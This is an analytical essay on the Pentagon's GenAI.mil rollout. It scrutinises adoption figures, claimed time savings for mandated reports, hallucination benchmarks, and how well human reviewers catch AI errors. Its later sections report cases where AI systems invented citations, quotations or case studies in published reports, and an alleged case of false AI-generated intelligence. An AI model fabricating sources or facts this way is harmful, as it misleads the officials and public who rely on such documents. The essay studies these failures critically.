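The number of AI users before the launch is uncertain. Michael said that the department had 80,000 in December 2025, just before the launch. Mazol gave the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025. If Mazol is right, the baseline leaves out everyone who took up NIPRGPT, CamoGPT or Ask Sage over the next eleven months, and the growth since the launch is smaller than it looks. Neither man said which tools the figure covered, or whether it included only regular users or anyone who had logged in. The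 1,775 percent increase in the title of Rogelberg's Fortune article is the rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million, so it depends on the same uncertain baseline.

The number of prompts is further evidence against Michael's "every day" claim. By May 22 the site had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), which cites a LinkedIn post by Michael's own office. That is about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, the total would have reached 57 million in 38 days. Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users is more believable, but the average up to May was only about 350,000 prompts a day, so use must have grown since then if he is right.

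The two September totals also conflict, because a site can't have more users in one week than it has ever had in total. Mazol's 1.7 million may have been out of date, since Edwards (2026) had reported the same number in early July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived. Estimates of the workforce differ too. Mazol put it at 3 million and Michael at 3.5 million, while Marcuse's percentage implies about 4 million, so 1.7 million users could be anywhere from 42 to 57 percent of the workforce.

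The count of "agents" is even less reliable. On GenAI.mil these are custom assistants that staff can set up with little or no programming. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000. Three weeks later, Stanley's written testimony put the number "deployed" at more than 60,000, and in June the CDAO claimed hundreds of thousands. In August Marcuse gave the figure as 100,000. Perhaps many of the agents that staff build are never deployed, which would explain the lower figure in the testimony but not the drop between June and August.

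Training has lagged behind use. The department promised free training at launch, but a week later sources told DefenseScoop that it had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training. Stanley reported that 30,000 people had been trained by mid-May, and Michael gave a figure of 50,000 in June.

Marcuse wrote that the site had processed more than 11 million documents by August, an average of six or seven per user over eight months. The fire truck report alone would need at least five documents. Unless a small group accounts for most of the uploads, the typical user probably doesn't load a full set of papers to draft a report.

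These counts show that the department made generative AI easy to get and that a large part of its workforce tried it. They were not designed to measure quality. A writer who sends Congress 16.7 percent when the correct figure is 16.2 still adds one user to the total, just as an accurate writer does. Glassman told DefenseScoop that the share of staff using the site was "an interesting indicator" but not his main concern, and that he was more interested in efficiencies.

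## How much time AI drafting saves

Cutting 200 staff hours to five is a 40-fold reduction, or a saving of 97.5 percent. A language model can easily write text 40 times faster than a person, but speeding up the whole job by the same factor is much harder because staff also have to gather the data and get the report through review.

### The arithmetic of 200 to five

Suppose a report takes 200 staff hours: 60 to gather data, 80 to write the draft, and 60 for coordination and review. This split is an assumption, since Michael gave no breakdown. If a model cuts drafting from 80 hours to two, the report takes 122 hours, a saving of 39 percent. If drafting took no time at all, the saving would be 40 percent.

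| Stage (assumed hours) | Without AI | AI drafts | AI drafts and helps gather data | One way to reach five hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 60 | 60 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Drafting | 80 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordination and review | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Total | 200 | 122 | 77 | 5 |
| Saving | | 39% | 61.5% | 97.5% |

For the total to fall to five hours, the other two stages would have to shrink from 120 hours to three. If 30 people each spent two hours on the 60 hours of coordination and review, the same proportional cut would leave each person three minutes.

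AI could plausibly speed up gathering information, for instance by pulling figures out of old files, but it can do less when an office hasn't sent its numbers. Software can also hinder the work. At the event where Michael spoke, Joe Kochan, who runs an industry group, the National Spectrum Consortium, complained that a language model installed by a government office for security reasons was stripping the attachments from emails to him (Hudson Institute).

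In Michael's example the papers already exist, so perhaps nearly all of the 200 hours went on drafting. Five hours for a first draft is then believable, but the whole job would have taken more than 200 hours. With the same 120 hours for gathering and review, the total would fall from 320 hours to 125, a saving of 61 percent. Whatever the split, AI would have to speed up at least 97.5 percent of the work to save 97.5 percent of the time.

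Multiplying the 195 hours saved by the 1,429 new reporting requirements that GAO gives for fiscal 2020 produces a generous estimate for the whole department of about 279,000 hours, or 134 work-years of 2,080 hours each. With the 39 percent saving from the table, it would be 54 work-years. Neither figure is a forecast, because 1,429 is the number of new requirements, not reports written. Even 134 work-years is the work of only about one in 26,000 of the department's roughly 3.5 million people. Faster drafting would matter more to a short-staffed office with a deadline, like Glassman's team, than to the department's total workload.

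### What experiments have found

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on professional writing. Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and brief reports, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That group took 40 percent less time on average, and graders rated its work higher. A 40 percent cut in the 80 drafting hours above would save 32 hours, or 16 percent of the time spent on the whole report. But the ChatGPT model tested is now several generations old, and the tasks took less than an hour and needed little research.

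OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) tests work that is closer to writing a report to Congress. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into test tasks, many with reference files attached. A typical task took an expert about seven hours and ended in a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other experts then compared the models' work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

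Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as an expert, counting only the time the model took to run. When they included the time an expert would need to review the model's work, and to do the task by hand if that work wasn't good enough, using the model was 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone, a time saving of about 11 percent.

The second calculation is simple enough to repeat. The expert needed 404 minutes without AI and 109 minutes to review the model's attempt, and GPT-5 took four or five minutes to produce it. GPT-5's work was good enough in about 39 percent of cases, so the expert had to redo the other 61 percent:

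Average time = 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

If the expert instead kept asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one was good enough, the speedup rose to 1.39 times, a 28 percent saving in time. Both results are calculated from averages, and nobody timed experts doing the tasks with GPT-5's help.

Stronger models improve these figures considerably. In December 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that its new model matched or beat the professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons. With that rate and no other changes, the formula gives a gain of about 1.75-fold, or a saving of 43 percent. Models have improved since then, but even one that succeeded every time would raise the gain to only about 3.6-fold, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review. A 40-fold gain would leave ten minutes for running the model and checking its work.

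The formula underestimates the time saved in one respect, since it assumes people start over when a draft is flawed, and most would repair it instead. A second model might also shorten the review. On the other hand, the GDPval tasks came with instructions and files ready to use, and no other office had to approve the result. Each task was also about a day's work, while Michael's report was five weeks' work for one person.

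### What government trials have found

Time savings were much smaller in the largest British trial, though it covered more than drafting. From October to December 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of a 7.5-hour working day (Government Digital Service, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*).

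The 26-minute average covers everything an office worker does, including meetings and email, so it is consistent with a large saving on one report. Someone who saved 78 hours on a yearly report and nothing on other work would average about 20 minutes a day over the year. But participants estimated the 26 minutes themselves, and the trial had no control group doing the same work without the assistant.

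The Department for Business and Trade studied the same product more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licenses for a similar period and asked staff to keep diaries of the time they saved. It also observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarized reports faster and better, and they wrote emails slightly faster. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were also slower and less accurate at analyzing data in Excel. The department found no good evidence that the time people saved had made it more productive.

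A mandated report involves several of these tasks. Based on the British results, the writer of a yearly report might have saved time summarizing last year's edition and lost some of it on the new figures. Those results came from late-2024 software, however. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, matched or beat the professionals on about 12 percent of GDPval tasks, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.2 a year later. The British results are therefore a poor guide to what GenAI.mil can do now, particularly with spreadsheets.

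People who estimate how much time AI saved them have to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and they can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 tasks and randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Programming isn't report writing, and newer models may well save programmers time. The difference between reported and measured savings has probably held up better, so Michael's 200 hours may be the same kind of guess.

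Saving time on individual tasks also may not raise overall productivity. Analysts cited by Rogelberg said AI was saving workers up to an hour a day, but productivity gains were modest or nonexistent because too few firms used it.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a trial of GenAI.mil comparable to either British one. The cost figures in its reports are an unusual substitute.

### The price on the cover

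The cost estimates on report covers began with Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, who complained in August 2010 that the department was "awash in taskings for reports and studies". He hoped that printing the cost would make people think before they asked for another report. The requirement covers ten kinds of report, including anything for Congress, according to a 2012 GAO study.

Staff work out the figure with an online calculator. They enter the time that military and civilian personnel spent on the report, and the calculator converts it into a share of their salaries. They then add other expenses, such as travel, printing and contractors. Suppose an analyst spent 120 hours on a report at $70 an hour, and a colonel spent 20 hours at $100. With $600 for printing, the cover would show $11,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

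The figure is a marginal cost, so it includes only work the department would not have done otherwise. If an office keeps a database of repair costs for its own use, the time spent on that database doesn't count. The figure also leaves out the cost of employees' health care and training.

GAO found the results rather unreliable. For six of the nine reports to Congress it examined, some staff had counted the time spent coordinating the report through its final review and others had not. This inconsistency could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. In the 200-hour example, an office that counted the 60 hours of coordination and review one year and omitted them the next would show a 30 percent saving without changing how it worked.

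Staff could readily produce the records behind only three of the nine estimates. GAO recommended that the department keep such records and verify the entries. By 2014 the department had agreed to keep records of some expenses, but it would not require employees to log their time, and it said that verification might cost more than it was worth (GAO). Checking Michael's claim would require those time logs. In an informal poll at a meeting of senior executives, many said the figure on the cover was of no use to them, which may explain why the department was reluctant to do more.

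The cost of preparing these reports varies widely, as does the share spent on staff labor. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 OM Overview*, a book on operation and maintenance spending that meets many reporting requirements, cost about $210,000. Nearly all of that was labor, or around 2,600 staff hours at an assumed $80 an hour. The department's *FY 2016 Annual Report on Cost Assessment Activities* (2017) cost $70,000, but only $5,000 of that was the department's own labor, so a tool that saved all of those staff hours would have cut the stated cost by 7 percent.

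### The same report before and after GenAI.mil

Three yearly budget documents have printed costs for both a mid-2025 edition and an April 2026 edition. GenAI.mil opened between the two, in December 2025, so comparing them gives a first look at whether costs changed after it opened.

| Yearly document | Mid-2025 edition | April 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget overview | $42,000 | $42,000 | None |
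| Operation and maintenance tables | $39,000 | $40,000 | Up 3% |
| Mandatory funding overview | $19,000 | $16,000 | Down 16% |

The budget overview is the closest of the three to a conventional mandated report, because it replaced an annual report that the department used to publish to meet a legal requirement. However, its figures are nearly worthless for measuring how much time AI drafting saves. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 Budget Request Overview Book* (2025) breaks the $42,000 down into $11,000 of expenses and $31,000 of labor. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) has the same total, breakdown and reference number, D-94104C3, though the calculator is supposed to give each report its own number. Most likely someone reused the old estimate and changed the date. If so, the figure doesn't reflect how long the new edition took.

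The operation and maintenance tables do have a new reference number. The Department of Defense (2025) put their cost at about $39,000, and the Department of War (2026) put it at about $40,000. A pay rise and rounding could account for the difference. But these tables come from a budget database and contain little prose, so a drafting tool had little to speed up.

The mandatory funding overview describes money that Congress provides outside the yearly appropriations acts. Labor accounted for $18,000 of the cost of the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) and $16,000 of the cost of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). At $80 an hour, that is a drop from 225 hours to 200, so both editions are close to the size of Michael's example. A 40-fold gain would have cut the labor cost from $18,000 to $450.

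AI may have saved those 25 hours, but many other things could have too. The staff who wrote the earlier edition, the 2025 one, may have had to work out a format that the next year's staff could copy. The contents also changed, from $113.3 billion of funding to a request for $350 billion. Neither edition's cost statement mentions AI, and the staff may not have used it.

The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) also helps to rule out very large gains, although it has no earlier edition for comparison. The congressional committees use it as a baseline when the department later asks to move money between programs. It was sent to them in February 2026, more than two months after GenAI.mil opened, and the cost printed on it was $226,000. If AI had already cut that cost 40-fold, preparing the document the old way would have cost about $9 million.

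These examples show that a 40-fold saving had not spread to every report by the spring of 2026. They don't rule out that it happened at all, because they are all budget documents and Michael was talking about an employee who writes up a subject from a pile of papers. For such a report, a drop in the printed labor cost from $16,000 to $400 would be good evidence for his claim, if the report's scope and the work counted had stayed the same. A fall of 10 or 20 percent would mean little, for the reasons GAO found, and an unchanged figure would mean even less unless the office had recalculated it.

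A comparison of many reports would be much more convincing, and the department may already have most of the data. In 2011 Legislative Affairs began adding a field for estimated cost to its CHARRTS tracking system. If offices have filled it in, the department could take all the yearly reports with editions from both before and after December 2025, ask which teams used GenAI.mil, and check whether their labor costs fell more than other teams' did. Teams that chose to use AI might differ from the rest, for instance by having lost more staff. The department could avoid that problem by randomly choosing which teams draft their next report with AI and having every team record its hours.

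## How accurate AI-drafted reports are

Outsiders can't check the unnamed report that Glassman's team praised, so evidence on accuracy has to come from tests of language models on other documents and from other organizations' reports that were released with errors.

### Staying faithful to supplied documents

Google researchers designed FACTS Grounding, the test closest to loading a pile of papers into Gemini and asking for a draft. It has 1,719 prompts, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that tracks the scores. Each prompt combines a document, a request (such as to summarize the document or answer a question about it at some length) and an instruction to use only that document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The longest have about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or very roughly 50 pages.

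*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it, so a two-page summary with a single invented reason is marked inaccurate even if the rest is correct. A response that dodges the question also fails. Without that rule, a model could get full marks for explaining a fall in a company's revenue by writing that the company had faced challenges.

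The scores date from December 2025, the month GenAI.mil opened:

| Model | Accurate responses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

Even the best model on this test failed about one time in four. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than the margin of error, although it came first when Cheng and colleagues averaged this test with three others. An office that always moves to the newest Gemini therefore won't necessarily get more faithful drafts. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these scores are a better guide to the models Glassman's team might have used than to current ones.

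The scores also depend heavily on how two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, mark the responses. Cheng and colleagues compared both with human raters on 320 responses. Their published percentages imply that people accepted 252 of the 320, Gemini 245 and GPT-5 only 205. Of the 68 responses that people rejected, Gemini accepted 35 and GPT-5 accepted 22. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people 79 percent of the time, more often than either model did. On average the two models accepted 70 percent of the responses, so if they were equally strict on the full test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would be nearer 80 percent by human standards.

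An earlier version of the test used the same prompts with different judges. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 percent on that version, according to LLM Stats. The preview may have differed a little from the finished model, but most of the 14-point drop probably comes from the change of judges.

In some ways the test is easier than writing a mandated report. The prompt writers avoided anything that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so the test would not catch a model that averages three percentages incorrectly, as in the fire truck example. "Accurate" also means only that the response agrees with the document. A draft that repeated last year's figure of $38 million for overdue repairs could pass, because last year's report is one of the supplied files.

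A pass rate for whole responses is hard to apply to a long report. If a typical response makes 15 checkable claims and errors are independent, a pass rate of 74.2 percent implies that about 2 percent of claims are wrong, since 0.98 to the power of 15 is about 0.74. With 30 claims per response, the figure would be about 1 percent. Both figures are rough guesses, because some responses failed for dodging the question and the judges made mistakes.

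Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a simpler test. Models summarize about 7,700 articles using only each article's text, and Vectara's software scores each summary for consistency with its article. In late 2025 the software flagged 13.6 percent of the summaries by the newly released Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also had rates above 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model, had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Stanley's plan to use smaller models where they suffice may therefore reduce accuracy less than one would expect, at least in plain summaries. Error rates were higher for long articles and for difficult ones, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. A Pentagon maintenance file is probably more like the manual than a news story.

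Models may also invent answers that the files don't contain. In the fire truck example, no service had sent a new repair cost, so the right response was to leave a gap. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tests this by asking about things the supplied documents never mention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, only seven of 35 models made up an answer less than 10 percent of the time, even at their best settings. The best, GLM 4.5, did so 1.2 percent of the time. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10 percent. A few models did better with more text, but most did worse. Michael's imagined employee would "load all the papers", which may be a bad idea if they include ten old editions that the new report doesn't need.

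### When the model looks for its own sources

Gemini for Government can also search the web, and models that gather their own sources do much worse in some tests. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions in reports with links. Software opened each link, and another model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

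For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94 percent of the links worked and 81 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 48.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on that last measure, at 77 percent. Nearly all these reports would reassure a reviewer who clicks on a few links and sees the right subject in the headline, even reports whose sources often don't support their claims.

A claim marked unsupported may still be true. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The software also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. A careful human writer who puts one footnote at the end of a paragraph would lose marks under that rule too.

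Other tests have produced very different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes DRBench, where the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another test, DRACO, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. The tests use different questions and marking schemes, so no single figure here represents the accuracy of AI research in general.

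When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150 per report, the share of supported claims fell from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4. The links themselves stayed good. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when combining too many pages. If so, a draft that cites 100 web pages may need more checking per claim than one that cites ten.

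### Hallucination rates for questions answered from memory

Gemini also has the lowest "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a widely quoted test, but that rate is of little use for judging a report. *All evaluations*, a results page from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists rates of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The 4 percent figure does not mean that Argon makes four errors in every hundred statements.

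The test consists of difficult factual questions that models answer without documents or tools, as *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains. The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model gets right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 70 right and 3 wrong and declines 27, so its rate is 10 percent (3 of the 30 it didn't get right). The second gets 95 right and 4 wrong and declines one, so its rate is 80 percent (4 of 5). The second model has a much worse rate, even though it gave only one more wrong answer and 25 more right ones.

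A low rate does suggest that a model will decline to answer when it lacks the information, which could help when the files don't explain why more trucks are out of service. But a model that does this on trivia questions can still misread a table. FACTS Grounding is the better guide for a report written from supplied files, even though its scores are older.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Michael and the department rely on employees to check what the model writes. Research on how well people do this comes largely from medicine, where doctors already review AI suggestions and AI-drafted notes.

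The clearest experiment used images, not prose. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. In fact the researchers had planted the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
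|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically rated two or three correctly, and a very experienced one rated five or six correctly. An analyst who has written the same report for years is presumably more like the very experienced radiologists, who still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

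Reading a mammogram takes judgment, so the experiment is more relevant to statements that also take judgment, such as why a program is late, than to percentages anyone can recalculate from the table. A reviewer who recalculates 209 out of 1,290 should catch a wrong percentage nearly every time. The experiment is also more relevant to reviewers who read a draft without opening the files.

Fluent writing could make matters worse, because a confident sentence looks as if someone has checked it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. Time pressure probably hurts as well, and Glassman's team was short of staff with a report due. Reviewers do worse under real workflow pressure, according to *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients.

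Human checking can still remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites evidence that checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Those errors are relatively easy to catch, since a misheard word often makes no sense and the clinician remembers the patient. The same paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the checker has to notice something that isn't there. The Navy's missing note about overseas stations is an omission of this kind.

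People also don't check everything. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70 percent of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. Skipping the rest could be sensible if it is boilerplate, but the survey couldn't distinguish good judgment from complacency. The figures are also the clinicians' own estimates, and people may misjudge how much they check as badly as they misjudge how much time they save.

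### Three errors in 150 statements

Suppose that a report contains 150 statements that someone could check, such as figures, dates and causes. If the model gets 2 percent of them wrong, roughly the rate guessed at above from Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, the draft will contain three errors on average:

150 × 0.02 = 3

If the errors are independent, the chance that the draft contains none at all is about 5 percent:

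0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048

Opening the right file, finding the figure and comparing it with the draft might take three minutes per statement. At that pace, checking the 150 statements would take 7.5 hours. That is more than Michael's five hours, even without counting the time to gather the papers and produce the draft.

A lower error rate helps a lot, but the draft has to be extremely accurate before anyone can safely skip the check:

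| Share of statements wrong | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 0.05% | 1 hour |
| 2% | 3 | 5% | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 1.5 | 22% | 5 hours |
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 47% | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 86% | 50 hours |

For a 95 percent chance of an error-free draft, the model could get only about one statement in 2,900 wrong.

The last column shows a drawback of better models. A full check takes 7.5 hours at any error rate, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which statements are wrong. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, someone could check six reports and quite possibly find no errors. It would be hard to keep that person's attention on the seventh, or to persuade a manager to pay for it.

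Partial checks still leave errors in most reports. A reviewer who verifies 70 percent of the statements, like the average clinician in the survey, and catches every error among them will still leave 0.9 errors on average. The chance of an error-free report rises from 5 percent to about 41 percent. This check takes five and a quarter hours.

In one assumed breakdown of the time, Michael's report comes down to five hours, with 1.5 hours left for all coordination and review. A reviewer could check 30 statements in that time. If the draft has three errors and the reviewer picks the 30 statements at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 49 percent, and the chance of finding all three is less than 1 percent. A spot check is still worthwhile because finding one error is a good reason to check the rest. Starting with the figures in the summary would be better than picking at random.

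Errors often aren't independent. If the writer loaded an old Air Force spreadsheet, every number that depends on it will be wrong. If errors always come in groups of three, and 2 percent of the 50 groups are bad, the average is still three errors per report, but the chance of having none rises to about 36 percent. Clustering produces more reports with no errors and more with many. It also makes checking easier, because a reviewer who finds one wrong Air Force figure should know to check the others.

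The count gives equal weight to a misspelled name and a wrong total, although a committee would care much more about the total. Five hours of drafting plus 7.5 hours of checking is 12.5 hours, which is still 94 percent less than 200. But an office that has heard it can produce a report in five hours may not set aside the other 7.5.

### Reports that went out with errors

In May 2025, the White House published a report on children's health from the "Make America Healthy Again" commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The report had more than 500 citations, and reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that at least seven of the cited studies did not exist. The Washington Post then noticed that some of the web addresses contained "oaicite", text that OpenAI's software leaves behind. The administration did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The White House press secretary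 blamed "formatting issues", and the administration posted a corrected version.

Seven faulty citations in 500 is an error rate of only 1.4 percent, though the real number may have been higher. A model can embarrass a government even with an error rate that would look good on a benchmark.

Deloitte confirmed that it had used AI in a report for the Australian government only after an outsider found errors in it. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, a review of the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleagues with work they had not written. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte refunded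 part of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may well be right, but readers have less reason to trust a legal conclusion when they learn that a quotation supporting it was invented.

KPMG's October 2025 report on AI agents in business made false claims about how UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found the errors. The Financial Times verified them with the organizations, all of which disputed the claims (The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*). GPTZero counted only five of the report's 45 citations as pointing accurately to real sources (City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*).

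KPMG took the report down in 2026 and said it was investigating. In a statement that appears in The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, it said staff should follow its AI guidelines, including "human oversight to validate content". KPMG did not say that AI had caused the errors. GPTZero did, and it has a commercial interest in finding hallucinations, but the claims about UBS and the others are false whoever wrote them.

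The Next Web mentions two similar cases. EY, another large accounting firm, withdrew a report on loyalty programs that appeared to contain fake footnotes. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy because of problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations.

GPTZero also found fake footnotes and invented citations in four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). The summary in that entry, which is part of the OECD's database of AI incidents, is itself labeled as AI-generated. Onweller and colleagues, who showed how often citations fail to support their claims, work for PwC's American firm.

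Most of these organizations had professional reviewers, and at least KPMG had a written rule that people must check the sources, but the errors still got through. Opening each citation would have exposed most of the errors, so either nobody did it or nobody acted on what they found. KPMG's rule is much like Hegseth's instruction to "distrust and verify" everything an AI tool produces.

GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", which spread when people and AI systems reuse false claims from a source they trust (The Decoder). A report required every year would be especially likely to spread them, because next year's writer will load this year's edition into the model. If this year's edition blames an invented parts shortage, next year's draft can cite it, and a test like FACTS Grounding would count the claim as supported.

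### The senators' request for an investigation

In September 2026, three Democratic senators asked for investigations into two reported AI failures in military and intelligence work. They were Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Armed Services; and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. Their letter asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

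One of the reported failures was in a strike on Minab, Iran, where an AI targeting platform allegedly relied on outdated geographical data. In the other, Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that allegedly contained false information generated by AI, and the military called off an interdiction operation as a result. The senators relied on public reports of both incidents, and the material they released did not independently confirm either one. They also asked the inspectors to find out whether there had been other significant, undisclosed targeting failures.

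If the reports are right, the Minab case involved old data and may have had nothing to do with a language model's writing. It resembles the outdated Air Force spreadsheet more than a fake citation, with far worse possible consequences. The Pacific case is closer to a mandated report, because staff produced a document, AI allegedly put something false in it, and the people who received it acted on it. If that account is true, intelligence officers missed the error despite being trained to question their sources, and a busy program office could easily do the same.

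The senators wrote that good standards should ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". At an error rate of 2 percent, an unchecked draft with 150 statements would meet that standard about one time in 20. The senators also complained that the department's AI strategy treated governance as an obstacle to speed. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* presents this as the letter's central concern. The senators did not ask about reports to Congress in the letter, although they sit on committees that receive them.

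### Missing denominators and human errors

These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports went out in the same period without serious mistakes. GPTZero looks for faulty reports and publicizes the ones it finds, but even thousands of sound ones would attract no attention. The benchmarks give rates only for fixed tasks with no colleagues, deadlines or signatures, so they can't show that a firm with a rule about checking sources will publish 40 bad citations.

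The cases also overrepresent errors that outsiders can check. Anyone can search for a study's title and find that it doesn't exist, and UBS knows whether it uses AI in the way KPMG described. Many mandated reports rely on internal records that outsiders can't see, like the fire truck spreadsheets, so an error could stay in a report for years without causing a scandal. If a report cites published studies, committee staff could look up every title in an afternoon.

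Human writers make mistakes too, as the apparently recycled cost estimate on the Pentagon's budget overview suggests. A fair comparison would count their errors in the same way. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* comes close to doing this for medical summaries. Clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records, some written by AI and some by other clinicians, and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and apparently 12 in the human ones. They called only one of the AI errors a hallucination. That summary gave worsening diabetes control as the reason a doctor had raised a patient's dose, when the real reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. The clinicians rated the AI summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases, often because it left out less.

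That is one small study of short documents, and the difference between 11 and 12 is not meaningful. The study does suggest that a language model given the full record can be about as accurate as a busy professional. A mandated report is longer and draws on many records at once, and the models in the other tests were less accurate under those conditions. Human writers probably are too, but the benchmarks above don't measure them.

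## What auditors and Congress have done

No auditor appears to have checked a mandated report that the Pentagon wrote with AI. GAO published two studies in 2026 that cover other parts of the department's AI work. In June, a member of the House proposed requiring the department to tell Congress whether it had used generative AI to prepare a report or briefing. The proposal probably never came to a vote.

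### GAO's two studies

The larger study, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on October 14, 2026. It was requested in the Senate report on the NDAA bill for fiscal 2025, and many of the Pentagon's own reports stem from the same kind of committee request. The study covers "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on six tenets in a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, testing and monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memo is not a department instruction, although the department has signaled that people should follow this one.

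GAO surveyed ten components about one AI project each. Six said they had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's output once it was in use. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

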